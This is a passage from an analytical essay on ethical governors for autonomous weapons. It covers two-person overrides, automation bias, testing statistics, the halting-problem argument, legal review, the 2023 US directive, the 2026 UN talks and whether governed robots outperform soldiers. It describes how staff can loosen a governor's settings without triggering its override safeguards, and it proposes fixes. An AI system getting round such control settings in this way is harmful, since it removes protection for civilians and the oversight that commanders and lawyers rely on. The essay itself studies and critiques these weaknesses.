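Requiring two people protects against one officer who is angry, confused or acting against orders, but it helps much less when both want the attack. An operator's immediate superior usually has the same mission and reasons to want it to succeed. A military lawyer outside the chain of command would be more independent, though getting the lawyer's approval could take longer than the platoon below the church tower can wait.

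Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the report to military lawyers would "hopefully" discourage illegal attacks. That depends on whether officers expect the lawyers to act on it. The magazine's account doesn't mention the international authorities, and without them only people working for the attacking state would read the report. A government at war would be reluctant to send outsiders immediate news of a possible crime, especially if the message revealed where its forces were. The government could give an outside body an encrypted copy to open after the war, but it would still have to agree to hand over the key.

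A larger weakness is that an army can loosen the governor without overriding it. If staff had entered a necessity of 5 instead of 2 in the convoy scenario, the table would no longer have protected the apartment building. They could also lower the certainty needed to identify a combatant. The two-person override procedure doesn't apply to these settings, and entering a different number wouldn't send a report to the lawyers.

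Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, argues that military doctrine and practice increasingly prioritize cost–benefit calculation for the sake of speed and scale, and that even how much civilian harm is permissible becomes part of the calculation. If she is right, staff may come to treat raising the necessity rating as routine tuning, although it could lead to more deaths than a single override.

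Leaving out the permitting override, as Arkin's group suggested, would therefore remove only the most visible way to get a forbidden attack approved. It might encourage staff to change the governor's numbers instead, leaving a less obvious record. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring two signatures and a report for every change that makes an attack easier to approve, including changes to the necessity rating.

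These safeguards still rely on the state's good faith. A government that intends to commit war crimes can leave the governor out, delete the logs or tell its lawyers to ignore them. The safeguards are more useful to a government that wants to obey the law but whose officers are under pressure to win. It is hard to tell how much the Defense Department wanted such limits. Arkin could only say that the department kept talking to him, which he thought might mean it was interested in more research.

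### What a signature means

Before a mission, the operator accepts responsibility for attacks that nobody has yet proposed. Arkin's group tried to make the robot predictable enough for this to be fair by ruling out learning during a mission and explaining any rule changes beforehand. The operator can therefore know the rules exactly, but it is much harder to know what the robot will encounter and whether it will recognise it correctly.

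People accept responsibility in ordinary life without predicting everything that could happen. An airline captain takes charge of an aircraft without checking every bolt, because mechanics have inspected it and she knows how reliable it is. Her responsibility consists mostly of duties she can carry out, such as refusing to take off in bad weather, and she is to blame if she neglects them. If she had no information about the aircraft and no power to delay the flight, signing for it would only give the airline someone to blame.

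The advisor gives the operator some of what she would need for the fuller kind of responsibility, because it explains the rules and lets her stop before launch. But she doesn't learn from the five steps how often the robot mistakes farmers for soldiers in this kind of terrain, or how old its map of hospitals is. Her commander has already approved every mission on the list, so declining one could be difficult for a junior officer. Once the robot is in the air, she can intervene mainly through the stop button, which needs a working radio link. If the link fails, as Arkin expected it sometimes would, she has accepted responsibility for attacks she can't see or prevent.

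Even with a working link, she may trust the robot too much. Psychologists call this "automation bias," the tendency to follow automated advice and overlook evidence against it. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that Patriot crews had trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

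The effect of this bias depends on what the governor has decided. An operator who trusts it too much when it blocks an attack will hold fire, and any mistake will at least not kill a civilian. The danger comes when it permits an attack, because she may take "may fire" to mean that the attack is lawful, when it means only that the attack passed the prototype's checks on the data it had. Too many unnecessary blocks could instead lead operators to trust the governor too little. If the cultural-property rule keeps stopping attacks on soldiers camped beside chapels, operators may get used to overriding it, and do so even when the chapel is full of people.

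Matthias, more sceptical still, called the human in the loop a diversion to persuade the public that the machines are not really autonomous in his interview with Reisener and Lehr. He described a robot that detects a muzzle flash and shoots back at the same spot. Waiting for a person's approval would defeat its purpose, since the enemy would have moved. He added that even a person who is present has no reason, in that situation, to contradict the machine. His argument is convincing for weapons that must react in a fraction of a second, but less so for an aircraft that has found a parked convoy, where an operator could have several minutes to check for civilians nearby.

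Operators may fall into the same habit with the advisor's tick boxes. An operator who has approved the same obligations on 50 missions will probably read them less carefully on the next. To measure this before relying on anyone's signature, an army could put a plainly unlawful obligation, such as an order to attack ambulances, into some practice missions and count how many operators tick the box.

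## Testing a governor and reviewing it in law

Planting unlawful orders in practice missions can show an army how carefully its operators read, but not whether the governor works. Someone still has to test the software and decide whether the weapon is lawful. That reviewer needs to know whether the governor applies its rules as written, whether those rules match the law, and whether the information it receives is true. A governor could do well on one of these and badly on the others.

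### What the 2009 simulation established

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in its own simulator, using the funeral and convoy scenarios. This showed that a program can intercept an attack, test it against stored rules and adjust the weapon before firing.

We can learn very little from this about how often a governor would fail in service. The same people wrote the rules, laid out the scenes and invented the damage limits, and the simulator always identified the enemy correctly. Two scenarios are also very few. If a system fails on a proportion p of missions, the chance that it completes n missions without a failure is

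(1 − p)ⁿ

A governor that fails on 78% of missions still has a 5% chance of succeeding on two in a row. Even if Arkin's group had picked its scenarios at random, two successes could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a governor that fails on three missions in four. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 at the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 missions in a row without a failure.

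A simulator could run many missions cheaply, but it would contain only the kinds of surrender and sensor error that its programmers thought to include. A long run of successes would therefore mostly show that the governor applies its rules correctly.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Method | Does the governor apply its rules as written? | Do the rules match the law? | Are the inputs true? |
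|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Can settle this for every combination of inputs | Can find contradictions between rules, but not misreadings of the law | No |
| Simulation | Finds errors in the cases that testers try | Lets lawyers see what a rule does in a particular scene | Only as far as the simulator copies real sensors |
| Field trial | Checks the whole system, in a limited number of cases | Can expose situations that the rules leave out | The best evidence, if testers know what was really there |
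| Legal analysis | No | The best evidence, though lawyers may disagree | No, but it can say how much checking the law requires |

The prototype's rules are well suited to proof because they combine true-or-false statements. If the rules used 20 such statements, a computer could check all 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Engineers could then prove that the governor never permits an attack while an active prohibition is true. But the proof would also cover the rules' faults. Engineers would be proving that the governor blocks a precise weapon from hitting soldiers camped beside a chapel, and that it permits an attack on a surrendering soldier if nothing in its data identifies the surrender.

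An army could test the rules against the law by showing several hundred scenes to military lawyers who had not seen the governor's decisions, then comparing their answers with the governor's. If the lawyers agreed with one another but not with the governor, a rule would need correcting. Disagreement among the lawyers could at least show where the designers had made a choice that the law left open.

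Field trials are the hardest to arrange. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman want a defence ministry's lawyers to be able to test each autonomous weapon to find out what it can and cannot do. In *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, the computer scientist Fleischman (2015) objected that Anderson and Waxman never suggest a suitable platform for testing such systems under the conditions of war. An army can hire actors to play civilians on a training ground, but actors who know that nobody will shoot them probably won't behave like people running for their lives.

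One partial answer is to run the governor, unconnected to any weapon, on sensor data from aircraft that people fly in combat, and record what it would have decided. The data would be real, but the sample would contain attacks that human crews had considered, and a robot's controller might propose very different ones. Investigators would also have to find out afterwards who the people on the ground were, which armies often fail to do even after their own attacks.

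### The halting problem

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, tried to show that some moral choices are beyond any computer, however good its information. Their argument uses a theorem from computer science about the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop on a given input or run for ever.

Running the program doesn't solve this problem. An observer will find out if it stops, but a program still running after a million steps might stop at the next one or never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can give the right answer in every case. The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction.

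1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer. Given any program B and input y, it returns "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. When D receives the code of a program B, it uses H to find out what B does with its own code as input. If the answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own code. If D stops, H must have returned "runs for ever", which was wrong. If D runs for ever, H must have returned "stops", which was also wrong.

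H is therefore wrong about D in either case, so a program that is always right can't exist.

Englert and colleagues turned this into a moral choice. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch, and a robot is holding her until it decides whether the software is safe. She has handed over the complete code and promises that the software always finishes its calculations quickly. The robot should keep her in custody if some signal could make the software send a train down a track where people are working, and otherwise let her go. One option is clearly right, and the code contains all the information needed to determine which.

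Yet no program can make this choice correctly every time. Take any program B and input y. The engineer could write switch software that receives a signal z, counts its length, n, and runs B on y for n steps. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers, and if not, it keeps the train on the safe track. The software always finishes quickly, because it runs B for only n steps. But a dangerous signal exists only if B eventually stops:

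(there is a signal z that endangers the workers) ⇔ (B stops on y)

A robot that always judged such software correctly would therefore have solved the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

In a military version, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles and are crashing whole convoys of them. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles and read the code of their autopilots. A drone must use deadly force against the convoy if the code is malicious, and must not if it is harmless. By the same reasoning, no drone can make the right choice for every possible autopilot.

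### How much the theorem matters for weapons

The theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on a governor of Arkin's kind. It rules out any single method that works for all possible programs, but engineers can still prove things about one program that they have designed to be easy to check. The governor's ordinary decisions also concern matters such as whether a target is near a hospital, which don't require it to predict the behaviour of unfamiliar software.

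Englert and colleagues accept that their cases are artificial. Their theorem concerns the worst case, and they leave open whether such cases are rare. They make no claim about what a human guard could do with the same code. If people can't always find the right answer either, the theorem gives no reason to prefer a human guard.

The harm also depends on what a machine does before it reaches a decision. The drone could try one input after another on the autopilot and attack only after finding one that caused a crash. The search would eventually succeed if the code were malicious, but would never end if it were harmless. So this drone would never destroy a harmless convoy, but hundreds of people might die before it identified a malicious one. Arkin's aircraft is in an easier position because it can fly on whenever its governor reaches no decision.

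The theorem matters more to the people who review weapons. Englert and colleagues imagine a defence ministry that has bought weapons full of components from a single foreign company and wants to check all the software for sabotage. No tool can do this for every program that a supplier might deliver. (Strictly, the theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but a single kilobyte of memory already has 2⁸¹⁹² of them, far too many to check one by one.)

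As a remedy, they would require the supplier to deliver a specification of what the software should do, the software itself, and a computer-checkable proof that the two agree. This leaves the difficult part to the supplier, because finding such a proof can be very hard but checking one is routine. They also want each machine to keep a log with an unforgeable digital signature. This approach would be a good standard for the governor's own code, but it would not help with the sensors, because nobody knows how to write a complete specification of what a civilian looks like.

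Englert and colleagues worry that a government could misuse their theorem to excuse a war crime as a "provably unavoidable" malfunction. That would be a poor excuse, since the theorem doesn't show that any particular killing was unavoidable.

### Whether the software is too complex to trust

Fleischman cites the halting-problem argument to support a broader argument from his own field, software engineering. He calls the governor project a fantasy because combat changes too fast and in too many ways for anyone to describe it completely in advance. He quotes Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who concluded that a system would need a description of all the relevant rules and facts to reason correctly about morality, and that this amounts to "a God's eye view" of reality.

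Fleischman's best evidence is an accident in July 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. He draws attention to a programming fault, although people often cite the case to show that crews trust computers too much. Radar systems on different ships shared labels for the aircraft they were tracking, and within a short time they had given the same label to the airliner and to a friendly military aircraft that was descending to land. This made it easier for the crew to mistake the airliner for an attacker in a dive. Fleischman thinks a software engineering student should have noticed the fault.

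This is a strong argument against trusting the robot as a whole, but it is weaker against the governor, which is small compared with the software that recognises people and vehicles. Removing the governor would not make the weapon much simpler, because the robot would still need almost all of the same complicated software. But a fault like the one on the *Vincennes* would probably get past a governor, because the false information would reach it as an ordinary input.

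Fleischman wants computer scientists to follow the example of David Parnas, who in 1985 resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could trust the shield's software because nobody could test it realistically before it was needed. A governor is easier to test, since an army could try it on low-risk missions and correct its faults. But success over the open sea would not be good evidence that the governor would work in a crowded town.

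### The smokescreen charge

Fleischman's second objection would apply even if the software worked perfectly. He calls research on governors immoral, an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes the development of killing machines look respectable. He suspects it also eases the consciences of the researchers who take the money. In his view, weapons that spare a country's own soldiers make it easier for leaders to start a war, so a robot that saves lives in each battle could still lead to more deaths by making wars more frequent. He fears people would come to accept war as permanent if they thought machines were fighting it ethically.

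Hellström took nearly the opposite view and thought even primitive rules were better than none. Much of the disagreement is about whether armies would build the weapons anyway. If they would, refusing to work on governors leaves civilians with less protection, but if a ban could succeed, governors might weaken the case for it. Fleischman thinks a ban could succeed and points to the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which 162 countries had ratified by 2014, although the United States and China had not.

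Events since he wrote fully support neither side. The autonomous weapons that armies have reportedly used in Ukraine show no sign of having governors, so their makers evidently did not need them as a smokescreen. But governments use the promise of more humane weapons to resist new rules. In September 2026, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate opposed any additional restrictions on autonomous weapons, claiming in the same statement that they have big advantages from the standpoint of humanitarian law.

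Someone can support a ban and still want governors in whatever weapons exist before it takes effect. But governors could give commanders false confidence. If a commander sends a robot into a town only because it has a governor, and the governor can't recognise surrender, the people there would have been safer if nobody had installed the governor.

### Legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article doesn't require it to publish the result or use any particular method, so outsiders often can't tell how thorough a review was.

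The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policies. Turkey is not a party either. Its delegate stated for the record in September 2026 that a new UN text requires legal reviews only to the extent that each state's existing obligations do, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

A lawyer reviewing a rifle mostly examines the rifle and its ammunition. Whether a governed robot is lawful also depends on its list of rules, its certainty threshold, the age of its map and where the army sends it. A lawyer could approve the robot for attacks on warships and forbid its use near towns. But staff adjust several settings before every mission, so the robot that flies may differ in important ways from the one the lawyer approved.

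The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) considered part of this problem in its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025). Under the draft, states should review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to delete "significant" because the word could make the rule too permissive.

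The wording matters because staff can loosen a governor by raising a target's necessity rating, without modifying the software. A government could argue that this is ordinary mission planning and needs no review. The lawyers could prevent this by approving a range for each setting and treating a governor set outside that range as a new weapon.

Under the draft, states should also test autonomous weapons, including through "realistic simulations" of their use in operational environments. Stop Killer Robots urged caution about this in March 2026. It also argued that people can adequately understand a weapon's effects only if the weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Arkin's governor is fairly traceable and explainable because it reports which rule blocked an attack. The image recognition that supplies its facts would usually be much less so.

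### The American directive

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that leave the people in charge of a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how it uses force. The department must also test whether a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt to it.

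A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to approve most lethal autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. It exempts some types, including certain supervised weapons that defend ships and bases, and it lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

The 2023 version of the directive does not require an ethical governor. A contractor could offer one as evidence that a weapon stays within its limits, and the testing rules would then apply to the governor as well. It is less clear whether a governor would help meet the requirement for human judgement, because the directive sets no fixed level of judgement. If a commander approved the governor's rules before launch, an official could decide either way on whether that was enough.

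### The UN talks in 2026

The United States defended the same flexibility at the UN. The expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and finished its report overnight on 4–5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described the report as non-binding and said the United States had sought leeway on how people exercise judgement.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that can't comply. But Russia, the United States and some other states secured cuts, and the final version doesn't mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

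These cuts matter for governors because a governor is part of a weapon's design, and a reviewer would want to know how reliable it is and whether people can trace its decisions. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the text more favourably, saying it still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. In both accounts, the text doesn't specify how a government should demonstrate this.

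According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries at the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons wanted legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had unsuccessfully proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules.

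Delegations disagreed partly over the wording of the mandate. Some would not agree to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one, the conference president explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In a committee of the UN General Assembly a month earlier, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate, according to Anews, but that committee can't impose rules on countries that reject them.

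### Whether built-in limits can replace human control

The December 2025 draft does not accept built-in limits as a substitute for human control. It treats them as one way for people to exercise it. Under the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary, and states should ensure it through several measures, some of which resemble parts of Arkin's design:

- limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks
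- a ban on significant changes to the mission's parameters by the system itself, including through machine learning
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it disable itself

The draft also calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, especially those concerning the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. It states that the laws of war bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". A governor's permission to fire could not count as that assessment. But the draft doesn't require a new human assessment before each attack, so a government could argue that its lawyers made the assessment when they approved the governor's rules.

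An earlier summary by a chair of the group comes closer to supporting that argument. As quoted in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, it describes an operator or commander exercising judgement partly "through constraints applied to the weapon system". A person still exercises judgement through the constraints, but may have applied them well before the attack.

States interpret the September 2026 text differently on this point. In a debate transcribed by the United Nations, Greece accepted the phrase "control and human judgment" because it made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms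 of control. A state that held the Turkish or Russian view could argue that it exercises human control through a governor whose rules its officers have approved.

It could not argue that the governor puts its robot outside the text altogether. In den Bosch recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have selected and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. Arkin's aircraft is ordered to engage "enemy convoys", which is a class of targets, so it would count as a lethal autonomous weapon with or without a governor.

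The International Committee of the Red Cross would leave much less to built-in rules. In a working paper for the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. Under that rule, the aircraft could not have attacked the soldiers at the funeral even if they had been standing in an empty field. The gunner's church tower would also be off limits, because a church becomes a military objective only through its use. A governor would then check only attacks on military equipment, but it would still have to estimate the harm to anyone nearby.

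## Comparing governed robots with human soldiers

Arkin's case for building armed robots depends on whether they would behave better than the soldiers they replace, whereas a lawyer reviewing such a robot has to decide whether its use would be lawful. He claims a robot with a governor could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he doesn't expect any machine to behave perfectly in battle. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that such a robot could reduce civilian casualties and property damage "even if still imperfect". He has also said he would not oppose a ban if robots proved unable to reduce civilian casualties.

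### Why a robot might behave better

In his chapter for UNODA, Arkin gives six reasons why robots may one day outperform people.

- A robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether a man is armed may shoot because waiting could cost him his life, but an army can let a robot wait and risk losing it.
- Designers could give it sensors that are better suited to the battlefield than human eyes and ears.
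- It has no fear, anger or frustration to cloud its judgement.
- It could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already believe. Arkin mentions this as a likely factor in the *Vincennes* shooting down the Iranian airliner.
- It could combine information from many sources before firing, much faster than a person could.
- In a team with soldiers, it could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence might discourage them.

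These are predictions. Sparrow refers readers to a critical reply by Ryan Tonkens, *The Case against Robotic Warfare* (2012). Some of the advantages don't require autonomy. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone can also wait before firing, because nobody is on board. Removing emotion also has a drawback, because pity sometimes stops a soldier from firing. Staying calm wouldn't protect a robot from false data, such as the confused radar labels on the *Vincennes*.

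### What American troops in Iraq reported

Arkin relied on a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team to show that soldiers often behave badly. In 2006, the team gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. The team asked whether they had mistreated civilians and whether they agreed with statements about how troops should treat civilians.

About 10% of the soldiers and Marines reported that they had unnecessarily damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked a civilian. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that all noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life or to get important information. Among the soldiers, 55% said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant,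 as did 40% of the Marines.

Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, accepts that Arkin used evidence about troops in Iraq to argue persuasively that soldiers are bad at behaving ethically in war. The survey of those troops shows that mistreatment wasn't confined to a few people. The true share of soldiers involved was probably higher than reported, since people have reasons to hide mistreatment even in an anonymous survey.

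But the survey doesn't show how often soldiers break the law on a mission. Someone who kicked one civilian counts the same as someone who kicked 50, and agreeing with a bad statement isn't the same as acting on it. Unnecessary property damage and kicks are also very different from the unlawful killings a governor is meant to prevent. The respondents came from one country's forces in one especially violent year.

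The survey gives some support to Arkin's point about emotion. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels. But the same was true of troops who had seen a lot of combat, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to anger.

None of this is evidence about robots. If we knew exactly how often soldiers unlawfully attack civilians, we would know the rate a robot had to improve on, but we would still have to measure the robot's own rate.

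### What a fair comparison needs

An army would have to compare robots and soldiers on the same missions. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that robots can replace soldiers like for like, especially where the targets are people. An army would probably send its robots after submarines and tanks, and leave much of the fighting in towns to soldiers. The robots could then have a lower overall rate of violations than soldiers even if they had a higher rate on every kind of mission.

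In the invented example below, robots break the law twice as often as soldiers in both settings.

| | Open country | Towns | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1 violation in 100 attacks (1%) | 90 in 900 (10%) | 91 in 1,000 (9.1%) |
| Robots | 18 violations in 900 attacks (2%) | 20 in 100 (20%) | 38 in 1,000 (3.8%) |

If the army replaced its soldiers in the towns with robots, violations there would double, even though the robots look much safer in the last column alone.

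The comparison also needs a single definition of a violation that covers both robots and soldiers. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, such as intent, which a robot doesn't have. Erich Riesen similarly argues in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, that machines can't commit war crimes because they can only malfunction or make mistakes. A researcher who counted war crimes would therefore record none for the robots, however many civilians they killed. It would be fairer to count every attack that hit people it should not have hit, whether the cause was malice, panic or bad software.

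Even a fair comparison of violation rates leaves out the number of attacks. Suppose an army's soldiers carry out 200 attacks a year and break the law in 5% of them, for 10 violations. Its new robots break the law in only 2% of attacks. But because none of the army's soldiers can die in these attacks, commanders approve 800 a year, which results in 16 violations.

If r is the rate of violations and n is the number of attacks, robots reduce the total only when

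n_robots / n_soldiers < r_soldiers / r_robots

Here the right-hand side is 5% divided by 2%, or 2.5. The army would see fewer violations only if it kept the number of robot attacks below 500.

Commanders might well order more attacks. Müller (2016) supports these weapons in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, but he gives several reasons to expect this. A commander may find it easier to approve an attack by a robot, and governments might start wars more readily, as Fleischman also thinks, or keep a small one going for years. Leveringhaus mentions a hypothesis that precise weapons have already made armies more reckless, because commanders trust them enough to use them in crowded places.

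A fair count should also include attacks that the robots made unnecessary. If 100 robot strikes replaced the shelling of a town, the number of attacks might rise while fewer civilians died.

### The case for using robots

Müller still thinks autonomous weapons would probably do more good than harm. Robots don't rape or take revenge, and they can wait for the enemy to shoot first. They also record what they do, which would make it easier to catch people who misuse them. Müller compares this to police officers, who are less likely to commit crimes when they have to film their own actions.

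Müller accepts that the outcome depends on how much less terrible and how much more likely wars become. He thinks the risk of war would rise at first, then fall once the other side had the same weapons, as with earlier weapons that let people kill from a distance. This is the weakest part of his case, because if both governments could fight with machines, both would have fewer dead soldiers to explain to voters, and the risk might stay higher than before. Many wars are also between a rich army and an opponent that could not afford such robots for years. His claim that robots follow orders more closely is reassuring only if the orders are lawful.

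Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, go further and would remove human soldiers from combat altogether once suitable robots existed. They would let robots fight only if their targeting judgement was at least as good as a human's and their programming followed rules that everyone had agreed on, such as the laws of war. They argue that such robots would be desirable, but leave aside whether anyone can build them.

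Part of the argument for governed robots is that soldiers get tired and frightened, which makes them shoot less accurately and sometimes commit atrocities. Another part comes from the writer Joseph Nadeau, who held that an action is free only if the agent had reasons for it beforehand, and that people mostly invent their reasons afterwards. Something in a computer program's code always leads to its decision, so Nadeau concluded that only machines can act ethically.

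If people hardly ever act freely, as Nadeau argues, we can't blame soldiers for the atrocities that are supposed to make robots preferable. Like a robot, a thermostat does what its design leads it to do, but nobody would call turning on the heating acting for a reason in the moral sense. Umbrello and colleagues don't need Nadeau's argument, because by an "ethical" weapon they mean one that follows the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

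They also suggest that these weapons could replace nuclear ones as a deterrent. In their example, a country threatens to answer an attack by sending a swarm of robots to poison the attacker's streams and burn its farms. A robot that followed the laws of war would have to refuse, so the threat would be credible only if the robots were not the ethical kind Umbrello and colleagues recommend.

Riesen sets a lower standard than Arkin does. He thinks a state should protect its soldiers from unnecessary psychological and moral harm as well as from death. Drone pilots are safe from enemy fire, but they can still suffer from guilt or post-traumatic stress. So if robots were merely as good as existing remotely piloted weapons at following the laws of war, a state fighting a just war would have a strong reason to use them.

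He adds that an army could hold its robots to a stricter standard, since losing one costs only money. It could require more certainty about who is a combatant, or make its robots use non-lethal weapons where soldiers would find that too dangerous. The engineer John Canning hopes to build a machine that targets people's weapons instead of the people, so a frightened farmer with a rifle might lose the rifle and survive. Riesen acknowledges that the argument for non-lethal weapons also applies to remotely controlled machines, so it is mostly an argument for keeping soldiers out of range.

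### Whether soldiers are the right standard

Sparrow's main objection is that Arkin compares robots with how soldiers actually behave rather than with what the law requires of them. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. Soldiers could always choose not to attack civilians, so we are right to expect perfect compliance from them even though they rarely achieve it. Sparrow thinks that only a moral theory concerned purely with the number of deaths could justify an army sending out a robot that it expects to break the law.

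This argument works well against an army that uses the comparison to excuse a robot's failures, but it is less convincing when a commander has to choose between sending soldiers and sending robots. Armies know from experience that some of their soldiers will break the law, and they send them anyway. If robots would kill fewer civilians on the same mission, a commander who chose soldiers would have to explain the extra deaths, and the victims' families would find little comfort in knowing that the soldiers could have behaved better.

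Some defenders of robotic weapons appeal to the wishes of the people in danger. The historian Brian Williams has argued that many people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that people who can choose only between two ways of being put in danger haven't freely consented to either. They may never have supported the war, and they might prefer robots only because the alternative is "poorly trained and/or racist heavily-armed 19-year-olds". He is right that this isn't real consent, but if the fighting will happen anyway, their preference still seems relevant to how an army should conduct it.

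Another reply to Arkin is that a robot could advise soldiers instead of replacing them. If its sensors and rules are better than a soldier's judgement, it could warn him that a building is a hospital and leave the decision to him. Arkin also proposes that a robot could monitor its team. Independent monitoring could be valuable, given how many troops in the Iraq survey would not have reported a comrade, but the robot wouldn't need to be armed to do it.

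An army could also require both a soldier and a governor to approve every attack. Suppose a soldier would approve 20% of proposed unlawful attacks and a governor would approve 10%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only 2%. The real figure would be higher, because both would often rely on the same misleading image, and because a soldier who trusted the governor might stop checking. Arkin's comparison should still include this option, because a robot that behaves better than an unaided soldier may not behave better than a soldier with the same technology.

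The main drawback of involving a soldier would be delay, and the weapon would need a working radio link if the soldier were far away. Some designers would have the robot ask for help only in difficult cases. Sparrow points out that recognising a difficult case takes as much moral judgement as resolving it. A robot that we can't trust to decide whether an attack is wrong may also fail to identify the cases in which it should ask for help.

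### Respect for the person who is killed

The remaining objections would apply even to a robot that never hit the wrong target. Sparrow bases one on Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*. Nagel thought people must treat one another as persons even in war. A soldier may shoot an enemy because of what that enemy is doing, but may not treat him as a mere obstacle. Sparrow argues that when a robot selects the target, nobody relates to the person who dies as Nagel requires, because no human decided to kill him.

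Sparrow himself sees the weakness in this argument. It treats the robot as the killer, but we could equally see the robot as a tool of the officer who launched it. The officer doesn't know exactly who will die, but neither does one who fires a cruise missile at a target 1,000 kilometres away.

Sparrow therefore relies on a second argument, about convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse doesn't make the dead man suffer, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him. What counts as contempt depends partly on what people in a society believe. A 2013 American opinion survey found strong hostility to letting robots kill people. Sparrow takes this to mean that most people think killing someone with a robot treats the victim like vermin.

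Purves and Jenkins replied that robots might be more respectful than soldiers. Nagel had also condemned attacking an army through the civilians around it, and a robot that was very good at sparing civilians would avoid this. Sparrow answered that sparing civilians doesn't show that a robot respects the people it targets, and that some weapons are evil in themselves. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins recount this exchange in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They add that other weapons considered evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause needless suffering, whereas a robot need not cause any more pain than a soldier using the same missile.

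This last point doesn't quite answer Sparrow, because a corpse can't suffer either. A better reply is that killing in war is already impersonal. Leveringhaus compares the robot's choice of one enemy soldier over another to the fall of a mortar shell. In both cases, a person decided to attack enemy soldiers, and one of them died because of where he was. If being killed this way violates a soldier's dignity, so does being killed by many of the weapons that armies have used for generations.

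Because the objection rests on convention, it is also less permanent than a ban would be. Sparrow concedes that if robots become a familiar part of war, public revulsion may fade, as it did with submarines, and the argument would then no longer hold. He thinks the outrage is more likely to grow.

### An understanding between combatants

Skerker and colleagues agree with Sparrow that using autonomous weapons is disrespectful, but for a different reason. Their five-step argument starts from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may kill one another as long as they follow the laws of war, whichever side is in the right.

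1. Everyone has a claim not to be killed.
2. A person who enlists takes on a role in which he gives up part of this claim. Enemy soldiers who follow the laws of war may now target him, and he may target them.
3. He can give up such a claim only to someone who is able to have moral duties in return.
4. A machine can't have moral duties, so no soldier has given it permission to target him.
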